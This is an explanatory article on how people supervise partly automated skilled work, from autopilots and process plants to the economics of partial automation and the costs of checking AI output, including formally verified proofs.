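# Human supervision of partly automated skilled work: which tasks suit automation and why

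## What does partial automation leave for people to do?

In partial automation, a machine does part of an activity and a person does, or is responsible for, the rest. Examples include autopilots, cars that steer themselves within a lane, and translation software. The person still has work to do, and some of it is new because they also have to supervise the machine. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, have examined partial automation since the early 1950s, at first mainly in aviation and later in industrial plants, cars and offices.

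When an airliner cruises on autopilot, the flight management system, a computer that holds the flight plan, works out the track and altitude, and the autopilot keeps the aircraft on them. *Automation Management SOP*, a flight-training procedure from the University of Dubuque, ranks this as the highest of four levels of automation, at which the pilot monitors the system and does not steer. One level down, the computer still shows where to fly, but the pilot flies the aircraft by hand.

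A pilot who is not steering still has several duties. In *Flightpath Management* (2022), its guidance to airlines, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects each pilot to know the aircraft's actual and intended paths. Pilots should also verify that the path is correct, intervene if it is not, and be fully capable of flying the aircraft manually. The crew divides these duties. The "pilot flying" controls the path. The "pilot monitoring" watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary, according to the FAA's *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017).

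The FAA insists that the pilot flying is controlling the aeroplane even when the autopilot is on. An airline policy that deals only with how to operate the automation can end up treating the equipment as responsible for the flightpath, and the FAA wants that responsibility to stay with the pilots at all times. While the autopilot steers, the crew still decides where to go, monitors the flightpath, corrects it when necessary and is accountable for the flight.

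### Skilled activity and four kinds of supervision

Flying is a skilled activity, one that people do much better after long practice. Practice changes how they act as well as what they achieve. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) describes studies of operators in process plants, where people control continuous flows of material or energy. Experienced operators moved a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, with as few adjustments as possible. Inexperienced operators kept overshooting, so the output swung around the target.

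Supervision is a general term for what a person does to manage a machine that has taken over part of a skilled activity. It covers four jobs with rather different demands.

Monitoring means watching a machine while it acts to notice, without being prompted, when something goes wrong. If the machine is reliable, hours may pass with nothing to notice. Researchers have studied how well people cope with this since the 1940s.

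When a machine needs approval, it proposes an action and waits, so the person at least knows when a judgement is due. In a weaker version, the machine goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action in time, so it acts even when the person is too busy or distracted to respond. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, summarise a well-known scale of ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. At the intermediate levels, the person decides, approves or vetoes.

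Takeover is the moment when a person resumes control from a machine. At that moment, the person needs both up-to-date knowledge of the situation and the ability to do the task by hand. A person who lacks that knowledge because a machine has been handling the situation is "out of the loop".

Checking means judging a machine's finished output before anyone uses it, as when a translator compares a machine's draft with the original. The draft doesn't change while the translator thinks, so checking avoids much of the pressure of takeover. It still takes time and expertise to find out whether the work is right, and for some kinds of work, checking takes nearly as much of both as doing the work from scratch.

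Partial automation may leave one person with four tasks. A pilot, for example, can check a route the computer has calculated, approve it, monitor the aircraft as it follows the route, and take over when the weather makes the route unusable.

### Giving each side what it does best

The oldest systematic answer to how people and machines should divide work is in a report on air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). Ten psychologists wrote it to advise the US Air Navigation Development Board on long-range research. They imagined four possible roles for people in a future system. Machines might do everything, leaving only production and maintenance to people. Machines might do everything while people monitored them. People might perform certain critical functions in a largely automatic system. Or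 people might stay in charge, helped by better displays and computers.

To choose among such arrangements, the group compared people's abilities with those of the machines of the day. The comparison became known as the Fitts list, after Paul Fitts, who edited the report.

| People appeared better at | Machines of 1951 appeared better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
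| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning (forming general principles from many observations) | Doing many different things at once |
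| Exercising judgement | |

Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, so they did not treat their list as a fixed rule for automating everything in the right-hand column and giving people the rest. The warning was justified, because in 1951 no machine could reason inductively, and sixty years later machines could. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) pointed to machine learning as an example, and to computers that outdid people at chess and, under certain circumstances, at recognising faces.

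The method has a more serious flaw than an out-of-date column, which could be rewritten. It compares person and machine one function at a time, as though the human share of the work stayed the same whatever the machine did. Bainbridge objects that this leaves out how the two fit together and how to keep the person effective by supporting skill and motivation. Fitts also came to regret making the list, and De Winter and Dodou quote a 1962 article in which he admitted having fallen "into the trap of trying to make a list".

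They still defend the list, arguing that it works well as a theory of which functions end up automated. Machines take over routine, repetitive work first, while people keep diagnosis, planning and dealing with unforeseen problems. That is a fair account of what machines take over, but it does much less to answer the critics' complaint about whether a person can do the remaining work.

The 1951 report did raise that problem, a few pages away from its famous list. Fitts and colleagues thought that people were generally poor monitors and that monitoring was among the worst jobs for keeping anyone alert. They also doubted that a controller who had not been following the traffic could make intelligent decisions in an emergency. They concluded that human tasks should be active and interesting in themselves. For safety, they proposed reversing the usual arrangement, so that machines monitored people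 and prevented them from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked somewhat like this, with people moving the traffic along and automatic equipment guarding against collisions.

### Four stages of a task

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what a person or machine does into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage separately and to a different extent. Dividing the task this way makes it easier to describe an arrangement where the machine does some of each stage than it is with the earlier Fitts list, which sorts abilities.

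Driving across a city, for example, involves learning where the car is and where traffic is heavy (gathering), estimating how long each route will take (analysis), choosing a route (decision) and driving it (action). A paper map leaves almost all of this to the driver, while a navigation app does the gathering and analysis. The driver still decides if the app lists three routes with their times. But if the app picks a route, and switches to another on the way unless the driver objects, it has also taken over most of the decision, and the driver only drives and can veto the app's choice. The driver may hardly notice this change because the physical work of driving stays the same.

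The model also defines the degree of automation as how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting a machine does, and how far it does so without a person's approval. The degree rises when the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives the example of an aid that helps pilots avoid collisions. To help pilots assess the situation, a modest version displays all nearby aircraft, and a stronger one displays only those most likely to be a threat. To help them decide, a modest version offers options, such as climbing or turning left, and a stronger one gives a single order to climb and may even carry it out.

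The scheme is still in use, though it is harder to apply to newer systems. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, apply it to generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request. They argue that this software performs all four stages at once and gives complete results to people with no training in its use. They consider it an open question whether findings from earlier research, which dealt with trained operators in narrow domains, apply to these users. A user who receives a complete result has little to monitor and nothing to take over partway through, so the remaining supervisory task is to check the result.

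### Bainbridge's argument

Parasuraman and colleagues start by observing that automation changes human activity rather than just replacing it. Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why this change can be for the worse. Her argument begins with the designer and concerns process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

Partial automation leaves the operator with the tasks that the designer doesn't know how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, since nobody chose them to suit a person or to fit together, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone do them. Designers who try to remove operators because they consider them unreliable and inefficient also make errors themselves, and these can be a major source of trouble in operation.

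The duties left to the operator will probably always include monitoring the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, taking over or calling somebody more experienced who can.

Taking over from an automatic system is difficult because the system gives up control when something is wrong with the process. The operator then has to diagnose a fault and stabilise the plant with unusual actions, often quickly. This calls for an operator who is more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to produce the opposite. Bainbridge expected unused skills to deteriorate, and a person who has not been controlling the process also lacks a detailed picture of its present state. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time to do this.

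Monitoring would be difficult even if human attention had no limits. The plant's owners installed the computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, yet they ask the operator to check that it is doing so properly. If rules can fully specify the decisions, the computer will apply them faster than a person can and take more factors into account, so nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it is unclear why someone whose judgement was not good enough to run the process should be able to overrule the computer.

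Automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Routine control keeps operators in practice and informed about the plant, even though it seems like dull work that should obviously be given to a machine. Without it, operators are less prepared for emergencies, which are at least as difficult as before. Bainbridge describes this as a paradox in which automation gives operators a task that only someone already in control of the process could do.

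The strength of the argument depends on the process. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends an automatic shutdown, so nobody has to take over in a hurry. Where a failure develops within seconds, as it can in some nuclear reactors, no person could respond fast enough, so the response must be automatic and reliable. The problem is worst in systems such as an aircraft in flight, which cannot simply stop but give a person some time to act. The word "arbitrary" is also open to challenge, because it describes a habit of designers, who could plan the human share of the work as carefully as the machine's. Bainbridge wrote partly to encourage this, and observed that people who are not under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

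### Three groups of activity

Time pressure is one reason to expect the effects of partial automation to differ between activities. It is greatest for people who supervise cars, aircraft and ships, because a vehicle keeps moving while its driver or crew work out what has gone wrong. Monitoring the automation and taking over from it therefore matter most in vehicles, where a late response can kill people.

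In skilled work that a person does alone, such as programming or translating, the machine's output usually doesn't need an immediate response. Supervision is mainly checking, and the difficulty is the time and effort that checking takes rather than the need to react quickly.

Partial automation may also leave people the activities they do with or for one another. Musicians in an ensemble and players in a team depend on joint action, which means coordinating what they do in time towards a shared result. A machine that took over one part would have to fit in with everyone else's. The audience may also care that a person is performing. Motorcycles are faster than runners, but few people would watch a marathon between motorcycles.

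Writing is partly work done alone and partly something done for other people. Readers of an instruction manual mainly want it to be correct and clear. They may not mind how much of it a machine drafted, as long as someone competent has checked it, but a person who receives a letter of condolence probably would mind.

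## When does it pay to automate only part of the work?

Whether a company has a machine draft all, part or none of an instruction manual depends largely on cost. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model a firm that chooses how far to automate each task, and work out which choice costs least. Much of the economics of automation has treated a task as either automated or not, which excludes cases where a machine does part of a task and a person finishes it.

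### Why a firm might stop partway

Their model covers tasks that consist of sorting things into categories, such as deciding whether an X-ray is normal and, if it isn't, what is wrong. The machine removes part of the initial uncertainty about the answer, and a person removes the rest.

Suppose a scan could show any of eight equally likely conditions. A person could find the right one with three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the possibilities. Software that narrows the eight conditions to two leaves one question, so it has done two thirds of the work. Li and colleagues assume that it also saves two thirds of the working time. In general:

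share of labour saved = (uncertainty at the outset − uncertainty the machine leaves) ÷ (uncertainty at the outset − uncertainty acceptable in the finished work)

The acceptable uncertainty is above zero because people make mistakes too, and the machine only has to match a typical worker. Once it does, the machine's share of the task is one and nobody needs to finish it. The assumption about working time rests on experiments going back to the 1950s, in which people took longer to choose as uncertainty grew. Those experiments mostly timed quick reactions and reading, so they are weak evidence about paid work that takes hours.

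Labour savings rise in proportion to the uncertainty removed, but the cost of removing it rises faster. A developer can improve the software with more data, longer training or a larger model, but each addition helps less than the one before. Li and colleagues measured this by training an image-recognition model in 80 configurations. They estimated that a small system could save 80% of the labour in a task with two categories. A system with four times the data, five times the training and a model twenty times the size could save 91%. In a task with 500 categories, the same expansion raised the estimated saving from 35% to 75%.

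A firm should keep improving its system as long as each improvement saves more in wages than it costs. If that remains true until the system is as accurate as a worker, full automation is cheapest. If improvements start to cost more than they save before then, the firm should stop improving the system and employ people to finish the task. If the wages saved would not cover the cost of building a system, the firm should leave the work to people. Li and colleagues put the cost of the engineering alone at about $3.5 million over five years.

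In their calculation, workers start where the machine stopped and spend no time checking its answers. Any time spent checking would make partial automation less attractive than it looks here.

### Does partial automation last?

To estimate how often each outcome would occur, Li and colleagues took 420 visual tasks, in 263 occupations, from the US Department of Labor's jobs database. They surveyed 3,778 adults with at least two years' work experience about how often workers make mistakes at these tasks. The respondents were recruited in 2023 through Prolific, an online survey platform, and reported being familiar with the occupation, although the paper calls them domain experts. A language model, GPT-4o, estimated how many categories each task involved, and five researchers reviewed its estimates.

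The results depend heavily on how many firms share a system.

| Who uses one system | Pay saved by partial automation | Pay saved by full automation | Pay for work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single firm | 8.4% | 2.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole US economy | 3.8% | 95.8% | 0.4% |

When each firm builds its own system, only about 11% of the visual work a machine could technically do, measured by pay, is worth automating, and most of that only partially. This work is at a few very large employers, since more than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing.

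When many firms share the cost of developing a system, it pays to build a much better one, and in Li and colleagues' estimates full automation then takes over almost completely. Most software already reaches firms this way, as one product sold to many customers. These estimates seem to conflict with the paper's conclusion that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run rather than a stage on the way to full automation. The estimate for sharing across the whole economy is an upper bound, but the pattern already appears when only firms in the same narrow industry group share a system. Tasks that account for 96.7% of the pay are then worth automating, and the systems that count as partial do 93% of the visual work on average.

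Falling costs also favor automating more of the work. The calculation already assumes that computing gets about a fifth cheaper each year while a system is in use, but it holds wages and other prices fixed. A firm deciding some years later would find each improvement in accuracy cheaper and would automate more. The rising cost of greater accuracy keeps people in the task only if the required accuracy stays unaffordable, and that requirement is no higher than the accuracy of an ordinary worker.

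Complicated tasks take longer to become worth automating. With systems shared across an industry group, it pays to automate nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, about 24% of their working time, because most of it involves only a few categories. Zoologists may have to tell apart more than 250 kinds of animal. Visual work takes up 13% of their time, and less than half of that is worth automating, and then only partially.

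A more lasting reason for partial automation is that most jobs include work besides the automated part. "Full automation" in these figures covers only the visual part of a task, and a driver inspecting a truck also listens to the engine and feels the tyres. Even with economy-wide sharing, the pay saved is less than 4% of all pay in the United States. What happens to the other work depends on how it fits with the part the machine has taken over, and a calculation that treats each task separately cannot show this.

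### When the qualities of tasks multiply

In some work, one badly done task can ruin the whole result, just as failed brakes make a car with a superb engine worthless. The value of such work is closer to the product of the quality of its parts than to their sum. The economist Michael Kremer proposed this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better.

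Alex Imas explains the model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*. In a small example, a worker has six hours for three tasks, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the three qualities, so two hours on each task gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. A machine can do any of the tasks at quality *q*. If it does one, the worker has three hours for each of the other two, and output is *q* × 3 × 3, or 9*q*. If it does two, the worker spends all six hours on the last one, and output is 6*q*². If it does all three, output is *q*³.

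| Machine quality (*q*) | No tasks automated | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | **8** | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 8 | **9** | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 | **24** | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 36 | **96** | 64 |
| 7 | 8 | 63 | 294 | **343** |

Bold type marks the highest output in each row. Automating one task raises output once *q* exceeds 0.89, less than half the worker's original quality of 2, because the worker can then do the other tasks better. Automating a second task raises output further only when *q* exceeds 1.5. Automating all three is best only when *q* exceeds 6, the quality a worker reaches by spending the whole day on one task. Between 1.5 and 6, output is highest when a person does one task, even if the machine is better at every task than the worker was at the start.

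These illustrative numbers exclude the cost of the machines, which can change which tasks a firm automates together. Suppose a machine of quality 3 costs the equivalent of 20 units of output per task. Automating one task raises output from 8 to 27, but only 7 remains after paying for the machine, so the firm is worse off. Automating two raises output to 54 and leaves 14 after paying for both machines. Gans and Goldfarb conclude more generally that firms may have to adopt machines in bundles, and may do so suddenly even if the machines improve gradually.

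The example also leaves out the wage, which matters most for the last task. At quality 4, replacing the worker cuts output from 96 to 64. A firm would still gain if the wage were worth more than the 32 units of lost output, ignoring the cost of the extra machine. Imas makes a similar point about investment. If a firm spends $10 million to automate one of twenty tasks, it still has to pay someone to do the other nineteen, but if it spends the money on the only remaining task, it saves the whole wage. So a person's work on a bottleneck task can become more valuable even as the firm gains more reason to automate it. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants.

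Supervision weakens the case for partial automation because it uses up time the machine would otherwise free. If the worker in the example has to spend two of the six hours supervising the machine, the other two tasks get two hours each, as before, and there is no gain unless the machine exceeds the worker's original quality of 2. The same is true if the worker has the extra time but spending more than two hours on a task doesn't improve the work.

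Other economists have asked whether a human bottleneck would last across a whole economy. Growiec's model in *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021) shows that better machines raise the value of human work as long as one essential part of a task needs a person. Once machines can do every part, further improvements lower it. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia study machines that improve with data from production. They find that even if no task can easily make up for a lack of another, automation keeps advancing until production depends entirely on capital. Where full automation is the end point, it arrives slowly, because the share of tasks that people do shrinks at an ever-decreasing rate. Both results are theoretical, and they address different questions. Growiec asks what follows if some task stays human, while Farboodi and colleagues model how the set of human tasks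 shrinks. A human bottleneck can therefore protect workers for a long time even if it eventually disappears.

### Why the order of tasks matters

O-ring calculations ignore the order of tasks. In practice, one step often feeds into the next, and people can save time by checking only the final result. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) describe a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. The data scientist might ask AI software to find the data, analyse them and draft the report in one request, then check only the draft. Demirer and colleagues call such a run of steps a chain.

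Automating a chain of steps can save time even when a person would do some of them better. Suppose each check of a report takes 20 minutes, the software gets each step right nine times out of ten, and a failed attempt has to be run and checked again. If the software only drafts the report, checking takes 22 minutes on average. If it also does the analysis, both steps come out right 81% of the time, and the average rises to about 25 minutes. Automating the analysis adds less than three minutes of checking, so it saves the data scientist time even if they are more reliable at analysis and could do it by hand in ten minutes.

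This reasoning assumes that checking the report takes no longer when software has also done the analysis, and that the check catches errors from the earlier steps. These assumptions are doubtful for some work. A well-written report can rest on the wrong data, and a reviewer who did neither the search nor the analysis may not notice. Automating more steps then seems more worthwhile than it is, because the undetected mistakes are not counted.

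There is some evidence that firms automate in chains. Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of what AI can do, records of what people use Anthropic's Claude for, and descriptions of the order of steps in business processes. The steps people gave to AI came in unbroken runs far more often than expected by chance. When similar steps appeared in different processes, people were more likely to use AI for a step if they also used it for the neighbouring ones. People used AI less in processes where the suitable steps were scattered than in processes with the same share of suitable steps close together. The pattern also appeared across a wider range of occupations, although there the researchers had to use a language model to put the tasks in order. Neighbouring steps may have other things in common that make them suitable for AI, so these comparisons support the theory but don't prove that chaining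 is the cause.

If chaining is the cause, better software may change little for a while and then a great deal. An improvement saves only a few minutes if it doesn't make a longer chain of automated steps worthwhile, but a slightly larger improvement may move several steps to the machine at once.

Tasks can also be connected when doing one teaches a person something useful for another. Managers who read customers' complaints themselves may make better decisions about the product. If software summarised the complaints, the managers might still read many of them to keep their judgement sound, and the software would save little time. *Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) models clusters of tasks linked by this kind of learning. Automating the first few tasks in a cluster adds little or nothing to output, because people keep doing some of them for practice or information. Automating the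 rest adds more, because nobody then needs what the earlier tasks taught.

In Gans and Goldfarb's example, by contrast, automating even the first task brings a gain. The difference lies in what the worker loses by giving up the task. Freed time is much more valuable when the task was a distraction from the rest of the job than when it was a source of knowledge. Routine control, for example, kept Bainbridge's plant operators informed about the process they would have to rescue. An employer who counts only the hours saved will overlook the loss of this knowledge and the effort of keeping skills in reserve for when the machine fails.

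### Removing the expert or the inexpert tasks

Partial automation that is profitable for the firm can be good or bad for the people who do the remaining work. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect depends on which tasks are automated. Automating the tasks that need little training makes the remaining job more demanding on average, so fewer people qualify for it, whereas automating the tasks that need specialised knowledge lets more people do the job.

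They compare two kinds of clerk whose work computers transformed over about forty years. Computers took over much of the routine bookkeeping of accounting clerks and left them with problems and exceptions. For inventory clerks, who keep track of stock, computers took over the more expert part of the job. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson give the results:

| Occupation | Tasks removed | Change in wages | Change in employment |
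|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Mainly inexpert | +39% | −32% |
| Inventory clerks | Mainly expert | −13% | +175% |

Many other things affected these occupations over this long period, including the growth of warehouses and online shopping, so two cases cannot establish the cause. But Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across occupations. Wages rose and employment fell where automation removed inexpert tasks, and the reverse happened where it removed expert tasks. The number of tasks removed had a separate effect. The number of tasks a machine can do is therefore a poor guide to whether workers will gain, and wages and employment may move in opposite directions.

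The effect on employment also depends on demand. Imas gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each becomes able to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one worker. If the lower price attracts enough new customers, the firm may hire more. So although the labour of Gans and Goldfarb's worker becomes more valuable, the occupation may grow or shrink.

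The firm can also change which tasks make up a job, including the task of supervising the AI. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans considers a hospital where AI begins to read scans that radiologists used to read. The hospital could have the radiologists advise other doctors and oversee the AI, or it could give the oversight to a separate specialist. This choice determines whether the person responsible for the AI still has daily contact with patients' cases.

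### The cases left to people

Firms often divide work by case instead of by task, with a machine handling the routine cases and passing the others to a person. Li and colleagues cite theoretical work by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, who found that the best policy for classification work is to automate the cases where the machine's prediction is most certain and send the uncertain ones to people. Once a firm does this, also showing people the machine's predictions adds little.

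The trouble is that uncertain cases often take people longer too. Canale (2026), in *The Last Human Gate*, analyses the effect for the reviews that large organisations carry out before they buy or launch software. Leaving aside the time spent on the automated cases:

share of labour left = share of cases left × how long those cases used to take, relative to the average × how much the effort on them has changed

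Suppose 100 cases take an hour each on average, and a machine handles the 80 easier ones. If the 20 difficult cases used to take two hours each, they accounted for 40 of the 100 hours, so automation saves at most 60 hours. The saving falls to 40 hours if the difficult cases now take 50% longer, perhaps because the reviewer has to work out what the machine has already done. Automating 80% of the cases then saves only 40% of the labour, minus any time spent checking the machine's routine decisions and correcting its mistakes.

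Canale extends the calculation to an imaginary organisation with the equivalent of 140 full-time reviewers, in which people keep the difficult cases, about 23% of the total. If the machine halves the effort on those cases and the automated ones need only a light check, the work requires about 44 people. If the difficult cases take 50% longer and the automated ones need heavier checking, more corrections and more technical support, it requires about 169, more than the original 140. These are assumptions rather than measurements, but the share of cases automated is the same in both versions, so an employer cannot tell from that share alone whether automation will save any labour.

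The volume of work matters here, as it does in Li and colleagues' calculation. In another of Canale's examples, five reviews a month take 120 hours by hand but 174 with automation, because the system needs 66 hours of support however few reviews there are. At 95 reviews a month, with the same support and the same difficulty, automation takes 7% less labour than manual review.

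## What makes a task easy or hard to hand over?

In Canale's calculations, the same share of automated cases could save labour or add to it, depending partly on how much checking the machine's decisions needed. How easy a task is to hand over depends on both whether a machine can do it and whether people can spot the machine's mistakes in time and without much effort. Software can summarise a 300-page contract in a minute, but a lawyer may need a day to check whether the summary leaves out an important clause.

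Comparisons between machines and experts often leave out the human work involved in handing over a task. OpenAI has tested models on 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, and people often repeat the claim that models finish such tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than experts do. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that this counts only the cost of running the model, not the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it into the rest of the job.

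### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give every task two separate costs. Wu (2026), in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a talk based on the paper, calls them the cost to do the work and the cost to check it. In simplified form:

cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

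cost to verify = checker's wage × delay before the outcome is known ÷ checker's experience

Complexity here means how much a machine would have to measure to get the task right. Better computers and more data lower the cost to automate, but neither appears in the formula for the cost to verify. The delay before an error comes to light ranges from milliseconds, for a programming error that stops code from running, to years, for an investment in a new company. This delay counts as a cost even while nobody is working, because someone remains responsible for any undiscovered error. Experience lowers the cost to verify because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out.

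Hiring a more experienced checker does not always make checking cheaper. A checker with twice the experience halves the cost at the same wage, but at three times the wage, the check costs 50% more.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, a task is worth automating if automating it costs less than a person's wage. It is affordable to verify if checking it costs less than the most an organisation will spend on that. These two limits define four zones, and ordinary tasks fall into each.

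| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Finding a time when six colleagues are free |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Planning forty years of retirement saving |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Mending a dripping tap |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Helping two brothers settle an old quarrel |

Anyone can check a proposed meeting time against six calendars, or see whether a tap still drips. Fixing the tap is in the artisan zone because robots are still poor at this kind of work. They succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to figures that Margondai and colleagues cite.

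Catalini and colleagues worry most about the runaway risk zone. Software can produce a convincing retirement plan for almost nothing, but its faults may not appear until the saver is old. The firm that sells the plan profits immediately and someone else bears the losses later, so the firm has little reason to pay for checking. Who pays for mistakes therefore affects which zone a task falls in. If the law made firms pay for bad plans, they would spend more on checking, and some tasks would move into the safe zone.

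The model is theoretical, and Catalini and colleagues do not estimate these costs for real tasks. Their formula also combines effort and delay, which don't always increase together. A translator with the original text can find a mistake in minutes, even if readers of the translation would not notice it for years.

Checking can also be partial. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how thoroughly to check. Early checks catch obvious errors, while deeper ones require redoing calculations or consulting a specialist. In one version of the model, the second half of a full check takes 40% more effort than the first half. A small change in the ability of the worker or the machine can then make the worker switch abruptly from doing the task by hand to delegating it with checks, or from checking to not checking at all.

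Several people may also have to repeat the same check. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that an author structures an argument once, but each reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct the reasoning. A clearly organised report saves each of these readers a little time.

### When machines do the checking

One objection is that machines can check work too. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that if work is hard to verify only because nobody has invested in the tools, verification should become easier as the tools improve. Software already has such tools. In an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini calls software a special case because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests.

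Mathematics provides a more striking example. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after its release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

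The people who checked the proof confirmed four things: that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly this statement, and that the proof is valid. To check validity, they used several independent programs, some of which have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files and provides the scripts so that anyone can repeat it.

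The checking programs cannot check whether a formal statement is the one people care about. Kevin Buzzard set out the four tests in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), and eight days later he warned that AI-generated Lean code needs testing before anyone relies on it. In a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard notes that OpenAI had released 290 theorems with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code did not even state the main theorem of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's check could easily have assumed so.

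Machines can also help check whether a formal statement matches the intended one. In *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), numerical tests took about 77 seconds and cost about 20 cents per statement, and translating a statement back into ordinary language took about half a minute and cost about 7 cents.

AI also makes it easier to check people's work. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that mathematicians can now use AI to formally verify their own papers. On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by hand, also became public. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

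Catalini and colleagues reply that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because similar systems tend to have the same blind spots. Suppose software gets 10 reports in 100 wrong. An independent checker might catch nine of the ten and leave one bad report, while a checker with similar training might catch only two and leave eight. The firm would see that checking was cheap and most reports passed, but would have no sign of the eight remaining errors. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend using models from different developers and checkers that don't share the first system's data or assumptions.

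This is a good reply when one language model reviews another's report. It is much weaker against Lean, whose checkers apply fixed logical rules, and Catalini and colleagues themselves list mathematical proofs among the things that are easy to verify. They also count any check that can be reduced to a measurable test as part of doing the work, so the remaining verification depends on scarce human time partly by definition. The practical issue is how much of the checking still needs a person. A person mainly needs to check the statement of a formal proof, but nearly everything in a retirement plan, since no test can establish today whether the plan will suit someone's life in forty years.

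Automatic checking also adds expense. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) studies coding agents, which write and edit software over many steps. Having a model check every step made a run cost 2.1 to 3.9 times as much as an unchecked one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that even with a perfect check, people still have to decide what they want. For example, a test can confirm that a booking system never sells the same seat twice, but someone has to decide whether customers may cancel.

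### How much time there is to intervene

A check is of little use if the result comes too late to act on. Bainbridge's recommendations for process plants in effect depend on how much time there is to respond. A process that is cheap to stop should stop automatically. If it cannot be stopped but can go several minutes without a response, a person has time to diagnose the fault and decide what to do.

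If a failure takes only a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. Bainbridge concludes that engineers should not build the process if they cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

When a failure develops slightly more slowly, operators may be able to gain time with responses they have practised enough to perform without working them out. They have to rehearse these frequently on a realistic simulator, for every type of failure that might need one. If the response involves more actions than a person can carry out in time, the machine should do some of them and a highly practised operator the rest.

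Automation can leave people less time to respond to a fault by delaying the moment they notice it. An automatic controller may keep correcting for a growing fault, so the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control. For example, a heating system can hide a failing boiler by running it longer each day. Bainbridge therefore wants automatic systems to watch for unusual changes and to fail obviously. If a person has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed the person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

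How easily a task can be handed over depends partly on how long an error stays hidden and how long people have to correct it once it shows. A flaw in a retirement plan may stay hidden for decades. When a car drifts out of its lane, the driver can see the error right away but has almost no time to correct it.

### Six criteria

Irons and colleagues tried to turn considerations like these into a scoring system. They applied 18 criteria, including complexity, risk, the need to maintain skills and whether workers enjoy the task, to nine tasks in three kinds of scientific work. Higher scores favoured more human involvement. Photographing biological specimens had the lowest score, 16, and was the only task that seemed suitable for full automation. Three tasks, including identifying genes in a DNA sequence, had the highest score, 35.

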